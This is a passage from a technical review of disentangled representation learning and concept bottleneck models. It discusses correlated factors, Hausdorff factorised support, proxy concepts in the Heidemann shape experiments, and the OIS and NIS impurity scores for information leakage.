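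Of these models, 360 learned from pairs that never broke the correlation. When one of the two correlated factors changed, its new value came from the values that usually accompany the other factor, so the change was often very small. These models were still much better disentangled than those trained on single images, and at every correlation strength many had a perfect DCI score. Another 720 models learned from pairs in which a correlated factor could change to any value, as if a hidden common cause had produced the correlation. The last 300 learned from pairs in which one correlated factor caused the other, so only the cause could change freely. The results were similarly good, even at σ = 0.1.

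A model can learn to separate correlated factors without seeing unusual combinations of them if it sees one factor change while the others stay fixed. Neighbouring video frames sometimes come close to this, for example when a robot arm moves one joint. Träuble and colleagues note that this is rarely possible for attributes of people, because nobody can photograph the same person with a different sex or ethnicity and everything else unchanged.

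### Whether a model should encode correlations

Tall people usually have long feet, so a model can describe most people accurately with one "body size" variable instead of separate variables for height and foot length. Maximum likelihood training favors this shared variable. Encoding the correlation is correct if the aim is to compress the data or generate similar images.

Träuble and colleagues give three reasons for separating the factors anyway. A model may later be used on a population with different proportions, such as another age group. A user may want to change foot length without changing height. And a decision about a person should sometimes ignore a protected attribute, which is hard if the same dimension encodes both that attribute and a relevant one. Their unfairness score, which measures how much predictions of one factor depend on the other, rose with the strength of the correlation.

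Of these, separate control has the most direct support, since a user of a sum-and-difference code has to adjust two dimensions together to change one factor. The evidence on robustness is mixed. The reconstruction test shows that an entangled model can reconstruct unusual combinations, but Roth and colleagues found that the factors became harder to predict from a β-VAE's code as the training correlation grew or the test images became more varied. A training method that improved disentanglement also improved these predictions, mostly when the training and test data differed greatly.

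Much of the conflict comes from fixing the prior in advance. A model could instead keep separate dimensions for height and foot length and learn a prior in which the two are correlated. In the Gaussian example, this would remove the 0.51-nat penalty and generate realistic proportions, while a user could still change either dimension alone. But a learned prior would fit mixed codes just as well, so the training objective would no longer favor separating the factors. Some models with dependent factors have avoided this problem by training with factor labels. Without labels, the method needs some other property that distinguishes separated factors from mixtures.

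### Factorised support in place of independence

Roth and colleagues' method, Hausdorff factorised support (HFS), assumes that the factors have a factorised support and trains the code to have one too, without constraining how often each combination of values occurs.

The Hausdorff distance between two sets is the largest distance from a point in either set to the nearest point in the other. For a batch of codes $Z$, where $Z_i$ is the set of values in dimension $i$, HFS computes

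$$\hat d(Z) = \sum_{i<j}\;\max_{(a,b)\,\in\,Z_i\times Z_j}\;\min_{z'\in Z}\;\big\|(a,b)-(z'_i,z'_j)\big\|.$$

In words:

1. Take two dimensions and combine every value of the first with every value of the second. A batch of 64 images gives 4,096 combinations.
2. For each combination, find the distance to the nearest actual code in the batch.
3. Keep the largest of these distances, which marks the biggest gap.
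4. Add up the results for the pairs of dimensions. Ten dimensions have 45 pairs, of which Roth and colleagues use a random 25 to save time.

Training minimises this distance together with the reconstruction error, since the distance alone would be zero if every image had the same code. The distance can replace the usual divergence from the prior or be added to it.

Roth and colleagues trained more than 20,000 models. The table gives median DCI disentanglement scores on uncorrelated test images. In the columns for correlated pairs, σ is 0.1, and in the last column, where one factor is correlated with all the others, σ is 0.2.

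| Dataset and method | Independent | One pair | Two pairs | Three pairs | One factor with all others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D, β-VAE | 0.707 | 0.716 | 0.556 | 0.371 | 0.380 |
| Shapes3D, HFS alone | 0.783 | 0.778 | 0.560 | 0.475 | 0.462 |
| Shapes3D, β-VAE with HFS | 0.912 | 0.809 | 0.676 | 0.479 | 0.635 |
| dSprites, β-VAE | 0.322 | 0.095 | 0.075 | – | 0.114 |
| dSprites, β-VAE with HFS | 0.499 | 0.197 | 0.173 | – | 0.158 |
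| MPI3D, β-VAE | 0.256 | 0.205 | 0.236 | 0.116 | 0.118 |
| MPI3D, HFS alone | 0.328 | 0.284 | 0.280 | 0.143 | 0.161 |

HFS improved on the β-VAE in every column. The smallest gain, from 0.556 to 0.560, came from HFS alone on Shapes3D with two pairs of correlated factors, and it was far smaller than the variation between training runs. On MPI3D, the best results came from HFS alone, with the β-VAE penalty set to zero.

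These gains also appear when the factors are independent. On Shapes3D, adding HFS to the β-VAE raised the score by 0.21 with independent factors and by 0.09 to 0.12 with one to three correlated pairs. The gain was larger than with independent factors only when one factor was correlated with all the others, where it was 0.26. On dSprites, the gain was largest with independent factors. HFS seems to be a better way to encourage disentanglement in general, but it is less clear whether it solves the problem that correlation causes.

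Another reason for doubt is that the correlated factors may have stayed almost completely entangled while the rest of the code improved. Each completely entangled pair takes 0.13 off an otherwise perfect DCI score on Shapes3D, and the β-VAE with HFS lost 0.10, 0.24 and 0.43 with one, two and three correlated pairs. A separate score for each pair would show whether the factors stayed entangled.

HFS may also help choose between models without factor labels, which Locatello and colleagues had found no way to do. Roth and colleagues computed their distance on the training images and found that models with a smaller distance tended to score better on uncorrelated test images. This relationship weakened as the training correlation grew.

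### What happens when combinations are missing

The assumption behind HFS fails if some combinations never occur. In the earlier example of two sizes and two colours, with values of −1 and 1, the formula gives the distance for a separated code and for one rotated by 45 degrees.

| Combinations in the data | Separated code | Rotated code |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 0 | 1.41 |
| Three, without small red | 2 | 1.41 |
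| Only large red and small blue | 2 | 0 |

When all four combinations are present, the separated code has no gaps, and its distance is zero whether the mix is even or 45/5. If one combination is removed, the rotated code has the smaller distance instead. When size and colour always agree, the rotated code needs only one dimension and has no gaps, so HFS encourages the entanglement it is meant to prevent.

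In practice, the assumption of HFS is violated whenever a combination is missing from the batch. In the 45/5 mix, a batch of 64 images lacks a given rare combination about 4% of the time, which does little harm. But with the diagonal recipe at σ = 0.1, some combinations are missing from the whole training run, so the correlated pairs in the results above violated the assumption throughout. HFS still helped, perhaps because the reconstruction term and the network's architecture resist rotation, or because most of the benefit came from the uncorrelated factors. An experiment that removed combinations one at a time while keeping the correlation coefficient fixed could distinguish between these explanations.

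### Later training methods

*Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias*, from 2025, also assumes a factorised support, but it checks combinations by decoding them into images. The encoder splits each of two images into ten parts. The method then takes each part at random from one image or the other and decodes the result into a composite image. One term in the training objective rewards composites that are realistic according to a separately trained image generator. A second term encodes the composite again and rewards a match with the parts used to make it, because the decoder could otherwise produce any realistic image regardless of its input.

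Its DCI score on Shapes3D fell only from 0.84 with independent factors to about 0.80 with one to three strongly correlated pairs. At the σ of 0.1 used there, two factors with ten values each have a correlation coefficient of about 0.95. The three-pair result is the most informative because, in the recipe that the paper follows, three pairs cover all six factors of Shapes3D. Completely entangling every pair would therefore limit the score to 0.61, and completely entangling two would limit it to 0.74. A score of 0.80 rules out both, although one pair could still be fully entangled. The β-VAE with HFS scored 0.48 in the corresponding setting.

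The comparison with HFS is not exact, because the compositional method uses a much more powerful decoder and its parts are vectors, which the researchers reduced to single numbers before scoring. They also do not say whether the test images were correlated. It is unclear why the method handles correlations so well. The researchers argue that its objective does not penalise them, but a rare combination should count as unrealistic under a generator trained on correlated images. Generators of this kind can sometimes produce combinations absent from their training data, which may explain the result.

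*Operationalizing Quantized Disentanglement* (Barin Pacela, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025) does not need factorised support. It instead uses sudden jumps in how common the factor values are. Suppose that objects above a certain size are much rarer than those just below it, whatever their colour. On a plot of size against colour, the jump is a straight line parallel to an axis. A smooth, invertible distortion can bend the line but cannot remove it, so a method can look for a code in which the jumps are parallel to the axes again. This recovers the interval between jumps that contains a factor's value, but not the exact value, and it works for correlated factors.

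Cliff rewards steep changes in the density of each dimension and requires them to occur at the same place whatever the values of the other dimensions. On ordinary Shapes3D, it had a mean disentanglement score of 0.80, compared with 0.71 for HFS and 0.70 for the β-VAE. The main results don't include tests on Shapes3D with added correlations, where Cliff might struggle. If size and colour were correlated so that the data lay on a narrow ridge, the density would change mostly along diagonal lines, and a jump at a given size would be visible only for the few colours that occur with it.

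In the same comparison, HFS beat the β-VAE by only 0.01, whereas Roth and colleagues had reported a gain of 0.21 on the same dataset. Barin Pacela and colleagues built on the earlier code, but they chose settings by the best single run and averaged over all ten runs, while the earlier figures are medians. The advantage of HFS evidently depends heavily on how researchers tune the models and summarise their results.

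Recorded information about where the images come from can also help. *Synergy Between Sufficient Changes and Sparse Mixing Procedure for Disentangled Representation Learning* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2025) requires the factors to be independent only within each group of images, such as those from one source or one class. Height and foot length, for example, can be correlated overall because both depend on age and sex, as long as they are independent among people of the same age and sex. Earlier theory typically required $2n + 1$ groups for $n$ factors, or 13 for Shapes3D. Li and colleagues proved that fewer are enough if each factor affects only part of the observed data. Their theory does not cover factors that influence one another directly, since these stay correlated within every group.

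In *Disentangled Representation Learning via Flow Matching*, Chi, Liu and colleagues (2026) also question independence as a goal, because dimensions can be uncorrelated and still mix factors, as the sum and difference of two factors can. Their generator turns noise into an image in steps. They divide each step into one contribution per factor and penalise overlap between the contributions in the image. This suits factors that occupy different regions, such as the colours of the floor and the wall, better than the size and colour of a single object, which affect many of the same pixels. Their main comparison does not test the method on correlated factors, because it uses the standard versions of Cars3D, Shapes3D and MPI3D, in which the factors are independent.

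## Concept predictors that rely on a correlated concept

Unlike an autoencoder, a concept predictor learns from concept labels, but training rewards any output that matches the labels. If two concepts usually occur together, a network can learn to detect one and use it to predict the other. It will then label both correctly in most images, even if it never learned what the second concept looks like.

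Several concepts can also act as a proxy together. Raman and colleagues proved a bound on the error of predicting a concept only from others that the model already recognises perfectly. Suppose that $s$ of these each have an informative value. When one of them takes that value, it gives the right answer about the target concept with a probability of at least $1-\alpha$, and each takes its value in at least a share $\beta$ of the images. Then some predictor has an error rate of at most

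$$\alpha + (1-\beta)^s.$$

The second term is the probability that none of the known concepts takes its informative value. With ten known attributes of a bird, α = 0.05 and β = 0.3, the bound is just under 8%, so a network could get the tail colour right more than 92% of the time without using the tail. The formula multiplies probabilities as if the known concepts were independent, but ten attributes that always occur together are no more informative than one.

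### Why networks learn the easier concept

The labels do not determine which of two correlated concepts becomes the proxy. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) studied this choice in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, using a version of dSprites that also varies in colour. In their training set, colour, size, shape and orientation always changed together, so any one was enough to predict the class. They then tested the networks on images that broke this pattern and scored the outputs against each factor.

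All three types of network relied on colour. When the researchers treated colour as the right answer, accuracy was close to 100%. Two of the types scored about 33% on the other factors, the rate expected from guessing among three classes. The third also made some use of size, shape and orientation, in that order. The ranking was much the same across ten random starting points, and when the researchers left out colour, the networks relied on size.

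Scimeca and colleagues' explanation is that many more settings of a network's weights implement a simple rule than a complicated one, so training is more likely to arrive at the simple one. *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue* (2019) suggests that when two cues fit the training data equally well, the network learns to use the one it can learn in fewer steps. When the researchers made the easier cue misleading in some images, the network also used the harder cue.

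Similarly, once a concept predictor can recognise an easy shape, it can use the same features to predict a harder, correlated shape. At a correlation of 0.89, this proxy is right 94.5% of the time, so only the remaining 5.5% of images push the network to learn the harder shape.

### One correlated pair of shapes

Heidemann and colleagues tested how strong a correlation must be for this to happen. They used the CLEVR-style scenes described earlier, with 10,000 images per dataset and six shapes as the concepts: cube, sphere, cylinder, cone, torus (a ring) and icosphere (a faceted ball). They trained an 18-layer network to predict the concepts, with no label predictor on top, and repeated each setting three times.

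One experiment varied the correlation between torus and icosphere from 0 to 1 and measured accuracy on an uncorrelated test set. Torus accuracy did not fall as the correlation rose, but icosphere accuracy dropped once the correlation passed about 0.9. When the training data was cut in steps to 20%, the drop began at weaker correlations.

The icosphere seems to be the harder shape, because its accuracy fell more when data was scarce, even when the correlation was close to zero. Smaller datasets therefore hurt it both by containing fewer images of icospheres and by containing fewer icosphere images without a torus. The experiment does not separate these effects, so 0.9 is not a general threshold below which correlation is harmless.

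### When two shapes always occur together

In a second experiment, Heidemann and colleagues generated a dataset for each of the 15 possible pairs of shapes, with a correlation of 1 between the two shapes in the pair. The table shows accuracy in per cent on an uncorrelated test set for six of these datasets, with the correlated pair in bold.

| Correlated pair | Cube | Sphere | Cylinder | Cone | Torus | Icosphere |
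|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torus and icosphere | 99.3 | 82.3 | 99.7 | 99.9 | **99.5** | **43.1** |
| Cube and torus | **44.0** | 99.5 | 77.2 | 99.9 | **100.0** | 99.3 |
| Cylinder and cone | 74.2 | 99.7 | **44.5** | **98.5** | 99.9 | 99.5 |
| Cube and sphere | **66.1** | **78.4** | 97.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.2 |
| Sphere and icosphere | 98.9 | **72.5** | 99.6 | 99.9 | 99.9 | **72.0** |
| Cone and torus | 99.2 | 99.6 | 99.7 | **67.2** | **77.5** | 99.4 |

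In some rows the network learned one shape and not the other, and in others accuracy fell for both. Heidemann and colleagues describe the second case as learning both shapes to an extent. The network seems instead to have learned a single merged concept, since the accuracies for the two correlated shapes add up to between 142.6% and 146.2% in all 15 datasets.

One would expect a constant sum if both outputs always give the same answer. The two concepts have identical labels throughout training, so the labels never require the outputs to differ. A shared answer can be right for both concepts when a test image contains both shapes or neither, but it is right for exactly one concept when the image contains only one of the shapes. The sum should therefore be 100% plus the share of images with both shapes or neither. That share is 44.4% if the test scenes contain two, three or four different shapes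 equally often, which gives a sum of 144.4%.

This also explains why icosphere accuracy can fall below 50%. The icosphere output detects the torus, and the torus label matches the icosphere label in just under half of the test images. A merged concept for sphere and icosphere, such as "either shape is present", would predict each label correctly about 72% of the time, close to the results in the table.

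A correlation between two shapes can also reduce accuracy on a third. When cubes always occurred with toruses, cylinder accuracy fell to 77.2%, although cylinders were correlated with neither. The correlation between torus and icosphere reduced sphere accuracy to 82.3%. Heidemann and colleagues suspect that similar shapes share features, so a network that never learns to recognise cubes also lacks features that would help it recognise cylinders.

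### Four ways to detect a proxy

Heidemann and colleagues used four checks, which differ mainly in what the tester needs.

| Check | What it measures | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrelated test set | Accuracy when the concepts vary independently | New images with independent concepts |
| Split accuracy | Accuracy on images that follow the pairing, compared with images that break it | Concept labels and enough images of every combination |
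| Concept removal | How often a correct "present" becomes "absent" after the tester removes the concept | A way to remove the object from the image |
| Pointing game | How often the most influential point in the image lies on the concept | An outline of the concept and a saliency map |

They applied all four checks to a model trained on half of the images at a correlation of 0.89. Accuracy on an ordinary test set with the same correlation revealed no problem, but all four showed that the model had not learned the icosphere properly.

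Concept removal can miss some merged concepts. Suppose a model predicts "icosphere" only when an image contains both an icosphere and a torus. Removing the icosphere changes the prediction to "absent", so the model passes, even though it would miss every icosphere that appears without a torus. A tester can catch this by removing the torus instead and checking that the icosphere prediction stays the same. Split accuracy would also reveal the problem.

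The pointing game depends on a *saliency map*, which estimates how much each pixel influenced an output. Heidemann and colleagues used Guided Grad-CAM, which computes the map from the network's gradients, and advise against relying on the pointing game alone. Adebayo and colleagues had found in 2018 that randomizing the weights in a network's upper layers has little effect on its Guided Grad-CAM maps, so a plausible map need not reflect what the network learned.

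Even an accurate saliency map can give a misleading score. In *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024) generated images of three playing cards, with each card as a concept. They measured the share of a concept's positive relevance that fell on the right card. Positive relevance is the evidence for the concept that their saliency method assigns to pixels. The share was mostly 70–80% when the cards were random, and similar when the researchers balanced the types of poker hand, which made some cards appear together more often.

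In a third version, only 11 cards appeared, always in one of six fixed hands. For most concepts, little of the relevance was on the right card, although concept accuracy was 99.99%, slightly higher than in the other versions. A network that can tell the six hands apart can label all 11 cards without recognising each one. The four of clubs and the four of spades, which each appeared in two hands, had most of their relevance on the right card. Other cards that appeared in several hands did not, so some variety in the combinations is not always enough to make a network rely on the right card.

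The five of clubs also scored well, but for the wrong reason. It appeared only with the five of diamonds and the ten of hearts, and the outputs for those two cards also relied on the pixels of the five of clubs. A tester who looked only at the map for the five of clubs would wrongly conclude that the network had learned it separately. Comparing the maps for all the concepts in an image avoids this error.

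### Two remedies

Heidemann and colleagues first tried to fix this by training a separate network for each concept, which mostly removed the loss of accuracy on shapes outside the correlated pair. With cube and torus correlated, cylinder accuracy rose by 21.1 percentage points, to 98.3%. With torus and icosphere correlated, sphere accuracy rose by 17.2 points, to 99.5%, but icosphere accuracy did not improve, going from 43.1% to 42.7%. At a correlation of 1, the torus and icosphere networks train on the same images with the same labels, so nothing in the training data leads them to learn different shapes.

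The second remedy was to give more weight in training to images that contain only one of the two shapes. The table shows its effect on single-concept networks, measured on an uncorrelated test set.

| Concept | Correlated with | Correlation | Accuracy without extra weight | Accuracy with extra weight | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Icosphere | Torus | 0.88 | 93.4% | 97.0% | 12 |
| Cube | Cone | 0.89 | 91.9% | 95.2% | 12 |
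| Icosphere | Torus | 0.94 | 71.9% | 80.6% | 14 |
| Cube | Cone | 0.94 | 75.6% | 83.2% | 18 |

Giving extra weight to images with only one of the two shapes is less useful than adding more such images. At a correlation of 0.94, about 300 of the 10,000 images are of this kind. A weight of 14 raises their share of the total weight from 3% to 30%, equivalent to lowering the correlation to about 0.4. In the earlier experiment, a correlation that weak did no visible harm with the full training data, yet icosphere accuracy here only reached 80.6%. This is probably because the training set still has only about 150 different images of an icosphere without a torus, too few to cover the possible sizes, colours and positions.

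These results may also be somewhat optimistic, because the researchers seem to have picked the best weights using the uncorrelated test set. The datasets had one correlated pair, whereas real datasets usually have many. An image that breaks one pairing may follow another.

If the correlated concepts always occur together, there are no exceptions to give extra weight to. The network then needs new information, such as generated images in which the concepts are independent, or the location of the concept in a few images. Heidemann and colleagues suggest both for future work.

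### Birds and traffic signs

Heidemann and colleagues also measured split accuracy on photographs. In CUB, they could compare 5,095 pairs of attributes, of which 119 had a correlation above 0.6. Many of the strongest correlations were between attributes of neighbouring parts, such as a blue forehead and a blue crown. Accuracy on images with only one of the two attributes fell as the correlation rose. For negatively correlated attributes, such as "small" and "medium-sized", the models did worse on images with both or neither. The traffic signs showed a similar trend, but with only 18 pairs and wide margins of error.

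For one of these pairs, the digits 1 and 2, the checks gave conflicting results. Split accuracy suggested that the models had learned the 1 but had trouble with the 2. But when the researchers edited the digits out of a sign, removing the 1 hardly changed either prediction, while removing the 2 changed both. The predictions also varied between training runs, and in some models neither digit seemed to affect them.

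The small number of sign types may explain this. Only the 100 km/h and 20 km/h signs have one of the digits 1 and 2 without the other, so a network can recognise those two signs as a whole and label both digits correctly without detecting either. Split accuracy tests for reliance on one particular concept, and it can miss a proxy that depends on several features.

The correlation between the two digits is only 0.64, a level that caused no visible harm in the generated scenes with the full training data. The other shapes in those scenes gave little information about the correlated pair. In photographs, many attributes and the class itself can contribute to the prediction, so a predictor may rely on a proxy even when two concepts are only weakly correlated.

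### Whether predictors use the right part of the image

Raman and colleagues tested *locality*, meaning that a concept's score depends only on the part of the image that shows the concept. The earlier results from their pictures of triangles and squares show that a predictor can violate locality even without correlations. Changing irrelevant pixels had a larger worst-case effect in deeper networks, even when the researchers held constant either the number of parameters or the size of the region each unit can see. Two common methods for making networks more robust did not reduce this effect below 0.6 without lowering accuracy.

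They also hid parts of these pictures and of two sets of photographs. One of these sets, COCO, contains everyday scenes, and its concepts are objects such as bowls and spoons. Each cell in the table gives the average change in a concept's score after hiding the relevant part, followed by the change after hiding an unrelated part. ProbCBM is a variant of the concept bottleneck model that represents each concept by a probability distribution.

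| Model | Triangles and squares | CUB | COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard concept bottleneck model | 0.500 / 0.052 | 0.113 / 0.107 | 0.144 / 0.095 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.380 / 0.355 | 0.035 / 0.034 | 0.024 / 0.020 |
| ProbCBM | 0.384 / 0.329 | 0.008 / 0.007 | 0.024 / 0.008 |

The standard model did about as well as possible on the generated pictures. Because triangles and squares are equally common, hiding a shape should change a perfect predictor's score by 0.5 on average, whatever score it gives to a hidden shape. However, worst-case changes to irrelevant pixels could shift the model's scores by the full 1.0, a sensitivity that hiding a whole shape does not trigger.

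Raman and colleagues see the two newer architectures as a possible improvement because their worst-case shifts were smaller, at 0.72 and 0.64. The masking results are evidence against this. On the generated pictures, hiding an unrelated shape affected the newer models' scores almost as much as hiding the relevant one. On photographs, their scores hardly changed in either case.

A concept predictor that uses a correlated proxy gives the same score when the part of the image showing the concept is hidden, because it never needed that part. Robustness to hidden image regions is therefore not necessarily a strength. In *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, Sinha and Zhang (2025) credit ProbCBM with semantic understanding, which they link to this kind of robustness.

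CUB labels apply to whole species, so a model must give the typical tail colour even when the tail is out of view. Using other parts of the bird is therefore partly a correct response to the labels. COCO labels describe individual images and create no such requirement, but hiding an unrelated object still had about two thirds of the effect of hiding the relevant one.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

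Saralajew and colleagues enforced locality on CUB by computing each concept score from a single small patch of the image. A classifier's accuracy at predicting species from the concept scores fell from 72% to 43%, close to the 37.5% they obtained from the true attributes of each photograph. Much of the information about species had therefore come from outside the patches. But when they trained with species-wide labels, the scores for body, wing and tail attributes still relied on patches showing the head, so limiting patch size does not ensure that a score uses the right part of the bird.

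Correlations can also come from data that the researchers did not choose. Many recent concept bottleneck models get their concept scores from CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, instead of training on concept labels. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues, 2025) compared CLIP's scores for parts such as a beak or a tail. On CUB, the average score was 15.58 when the part was visible, 15.61 when it was missing from an image of the same class, and 12.73 for a class that does not have the part. The score evidently depended on the kind of object and hardly at all on whether the part was visible. Images without the part scored higher than images with it in half of the comparisons on CUB and in 40% on two other datasets.

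*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) reports a similar effect in edited images. When the researchers replaced the pixels showing the sea and the freight in pictures of ships, the networks' internal representations still indicated both concepts. Across all tested classes, the networks still predicted the correct class for 96% of the edited images.

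When a concept is hard to see in the images, the problem is easier to notice if the detector can't rely on a correlated concept. In the robot images of Skirzyński and colleagues, knees are almost impossible to see, and the knee detector performed no better than chance. If knees had been strongly correlated with a visible part, the detector could have scored well, and the high score would have hidden the problem.

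*Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez, 2026) tests whether models trained separately on the same concepts are interchangeable by combining the concept predictor of one model with the label predictor of another. On CUB, this swap lowered species accuracy by only 0.49 percentage points for standard jointly trained models, and the concept predictors agreed on 95.7% of the attributes.

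The predictors could agree in this way without detecting the attributes. They all trained on the same photographs with the same correlations, so they could all have learned the same proxies, and swapping them would then make little difference. As Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez note, a predictor trained on correct labels can still use a blue background to predict "wings" if the two always occur together. Swapping is better at revealing information that only a model's own label predictor can interpret. On generated pictures of coloured shapes, the researchers reduced the weight on the concept labels during joint training. The models still classified the images almost perfectly, but their accuracy fell to chance when they swapped the predictors.

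## Measuring extra information in concept predictions

Leakage is possible because a concept bottleneck model usually passes numbers to its label predictor instead of yes-or-no answers. For example, the predictor can learn that an output of 0.97 for "large" goes with blue objects and 0.99 with red ones.

### How a probability carries a message

Suppose the label is the object's colour, red and blue are equally common, and the only concept is "large". If the concept predictor outputs 0.99 for every large object and 0.01 for every small one, the label predictor has to guess the colour, at an average loss of 0.69 nats. If the outputs for blue objects are 0.97 and 0.03 instead, the label loss can fall almost to zero. The concept loss rises by only 0.01 nats, so joint training favours encoding colour this way unless the weight on the concept loss is about 70 or more. A smaller gap between the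 outputs for red and blue objects would raise the concept loss even less.

Leakage can also occur when the label has no influence on the concept predictor. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, trained a model to tell odd from even handwritten digits. Its two concepts were "is a four" and "is a five", but the images contained no fours or fives, so the true concepts were always "absent" and gave no information about the label. They trained the concept predictor first, then fitted the label predictor to its outputs. The label predictor was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

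The extra accuracy arises because a classifier's probability depends on how far the image is from the boundary between "four" and "not a four", which reveals something about what the digit looks like. In this model, the outputs for both concepts were strongly correlated with the main direction of variation among the images (coefficients of −0.72 and −0.67). That direction alone was enough to predict whether a digit was odd or even with 86% accuracy.

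Leakage gets worse when a concept is missing. Mahinpei and colleagues also used data with three independent yes/no concepts, where the label was 1 if at least two were true. They trained a model jointly on only two of the concepts and measured its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. Predicting the label from the true values of the two concepts gives an AUC of at most 0.875, but the model reached 0.999. Each of its two concept outputs also predicted the missing concept with an AUC of about 0.75.

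A model with a spare, unlabelled output for the missing concept did not reliably learn that concept. In tests of concept whitening, which removes linear correlation between concept representations, each representation still contained information about the other concepts, because uncorrelated variables can be dependent.

Rounding the outputs to 0 or 1 removes most of this extra information. In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), soft outputs gave high label accuracy on data where the true concepts were uninformative, and rounding lowered it to about 50%. However, rounding is not a complete solution, since Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes/no concepts can together capture a lot about an image.

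### Information that the true concepts share

In the 45/5 mix of size and colour, a perfect size prediction also gives the right colour in 90% of images. This isn't leakage, because the true size is just as informative. It would be leakage if the size output alone identified the colour in 99% of images. If size and colour were independent, even 60% would be leakage.

A tester therefore needs to compare each predicted concept with its true value. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues do this with the *oracle impurity score* (OIS):

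1. For each pair of concepts $i$ and $j$, train a small network to predict the true concept $j$ from the model's output for concept $i$. Its AUC on held-out images is $\hat\pi_{ij}$.
2. Repeat this with the true value of concept $i$ in place of the output, which gives $\pi_{ij}$.
3. Combine the differences for all $k$ concepts:

$$\text{OIS} = \frac{2}{k}\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\left(\hat\pi_{ij} - \pi_{ij}\right)^2}.$$

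A model might predict two balanced concepts perfectly, while each output also predicts the other concept with an AUC of 0.8. If the concepts are independent, their true values predict each other with an AUC of 0.5. Both differences are then 0.3, and the OIS is $\sqrt{0.3^2 + 0.3^2} = 0.42$. If the concepts instead have a correlation coefficient of 0.6, their true values also predict each other with an AUC of $(1 + 0.6)/2 = 0.8$, so the OIS is correctly 0.

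The same subtraction can hide a model's use of a proxy. Suppose a model outputs concept 1 for both concepts, as Heidemann and colleagues' networks did when they used the ring to predict the ball. At a correlation of $r$, the second output predicts concept 1 too well and concept 2 not well enough, each by $(1-r)/2$, so the OIS is $0.71(1-r)$. It falls from 0.71 for independent concepts to 0.08 at a correlation of 0.89, although the model uses the same proxy in both cases.

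The failure is even harder to notice with more concepts. If the other four shapes in Heidemann and colleagues' scenes were perfectly predicted and independent of this pair, the OIS at 0.89 would be only 0.026. Computing the score on an uncorrelated test set prevents correlation from reducing its sensitivity, since $r$ is then zero whatever the correlation in training. Additional concepts would still dilute the score, so a tester should also inspect the matrix of differences.

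The OIS also counts missing information as impurity, because it squares the differences. With two independent concepts, the score is 0.71 whether both outputs copy concept 1, each output perfectly encodes both concepts, or both outputs are pure noise. Telling these cases apart requires the matrix.

### Messages spread over several outputs

The OIS measures one output at a time, so it can miss information that only a combination of outputs provides. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues therefore define the *niche impurity score* (NIS). For each concept, they set aside its niche, which is the set of outputs whose absolute correlation with the concept exceeds a threshold β. A small network then predicts the concept from the remaining outputs. The NIS is the network's AUC, averaged over the concepts and over thresholds from 0 to 1.

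A NIS of 0.5 means that the remaining outputs contain no information about the concepts, and 1 means that they fully determine every concept. Unlike the OIS, the NIS does not subtract the information that the true concepts contain about one another, so it exceeds 0.5 for a perfect model if the concepts are correlated. At high thresholds, a concept's own output can also fall outside its niche, which raises the score further.

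### Tests of the impurity scores

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues first tested the scores on outputs they constructed by hand. They drew 3,000 samples of five yes/no concepts by thresholding Gaussian variables with a covariance of 0.25. In the pure version, absent concepts got random values between 0 and 0.05, and present ones got values between 0.95 and 1. In the impure version, they divided each range into 16 intervals, one for each combination of the other four concepts. Each output still predicted its own concept correctly, but its exact value also identified the other four.

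| Score | Pure outputs | Impure outputs |
|---|---|---|
| OIS (lower is better) | 4.7% | 22.6% |
| NIS (lower is better) | 66.3% | 72.4% |
| MIG (higher is better) | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| SAP (higher is better) | 48.7% | 48.8% |
| DCI disentanglement (higher is better) | 99.99% | 99.50% |

MIG probably did not detect the messages because its bins were too wide. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues sorted the values into 20 bins, each about 0.05 wide, so all the values for "absent" fell into one bin and all the values for "present" into another. The simple classifiers behind SAP cannot easily use a code made of 16 narrow intervals.

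The OIS detected the messages but underestimated how much information they carried. If the networks could decode the messages, they would predict every concept perfectly from any output, and the OIS would be about 75%. The small networks recovered only part of this information because each interval was 0.003 wide. A low OIS can therefore mean that the code is too fine for the networks used in the test. On trained models, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that the score was stable once these networks had at least 32 hidden units.

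The pure outputs' NIS of 66.3% is mostly due to the correlation among the true concepts. With a covariance of 0.25, any four concepts together predict the fifth with an AUC of about 0.65.

In trained models, outputs with fewer restrictions were less pure. Models that passed on logits had higher OIS than models that passed on probabilities, and concept whitening was less pure when it kept a map of activations for each concept instead of one number. The NIS showed the same pattern except for logits on Shapes3D. Smaller networks also had higher OIS and lower concept accuracy, especially when the concept predictor was the smaller part.

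The next experiment used the dSprites images in which background brightness matches the class in 75% of the training set. In validation, the model trained on them had similar concept accuracy to an identical model trained on clean images, but higher label accuracy. On clean test images, both models still predicted the concepts well, but the model trained with the background cue often got the class wrong. The correct concepts determine the class in this task, so that model's label predictor must have used additional information in the concept outputs. The model also had higher OIS and NIS than the one trained on clean images.

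The scores can detect a brightness cue even though brightness is not a concept, because brightness indicates the class and the class indicates some of the concepts. This works only on images where the brightness varies. On clean images, a higher score must come from other information about the class.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also replaced randomly chosen concept predictions with correct values. They compared two dSprites models with similar concept and label accuracy, one of which passed probabilities to its label predictor while the other passed logits. Corrections improved the probability model's label accuracy but reduced that of the logit model, which had the higher OIS and NIS. Because the two models need different replacement values, the researchers repeated the test with two logit models whose label predictors differed in size. Corrections helped the model with the larger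 label predictor and harmed the other, which again had the higher impurity scores.

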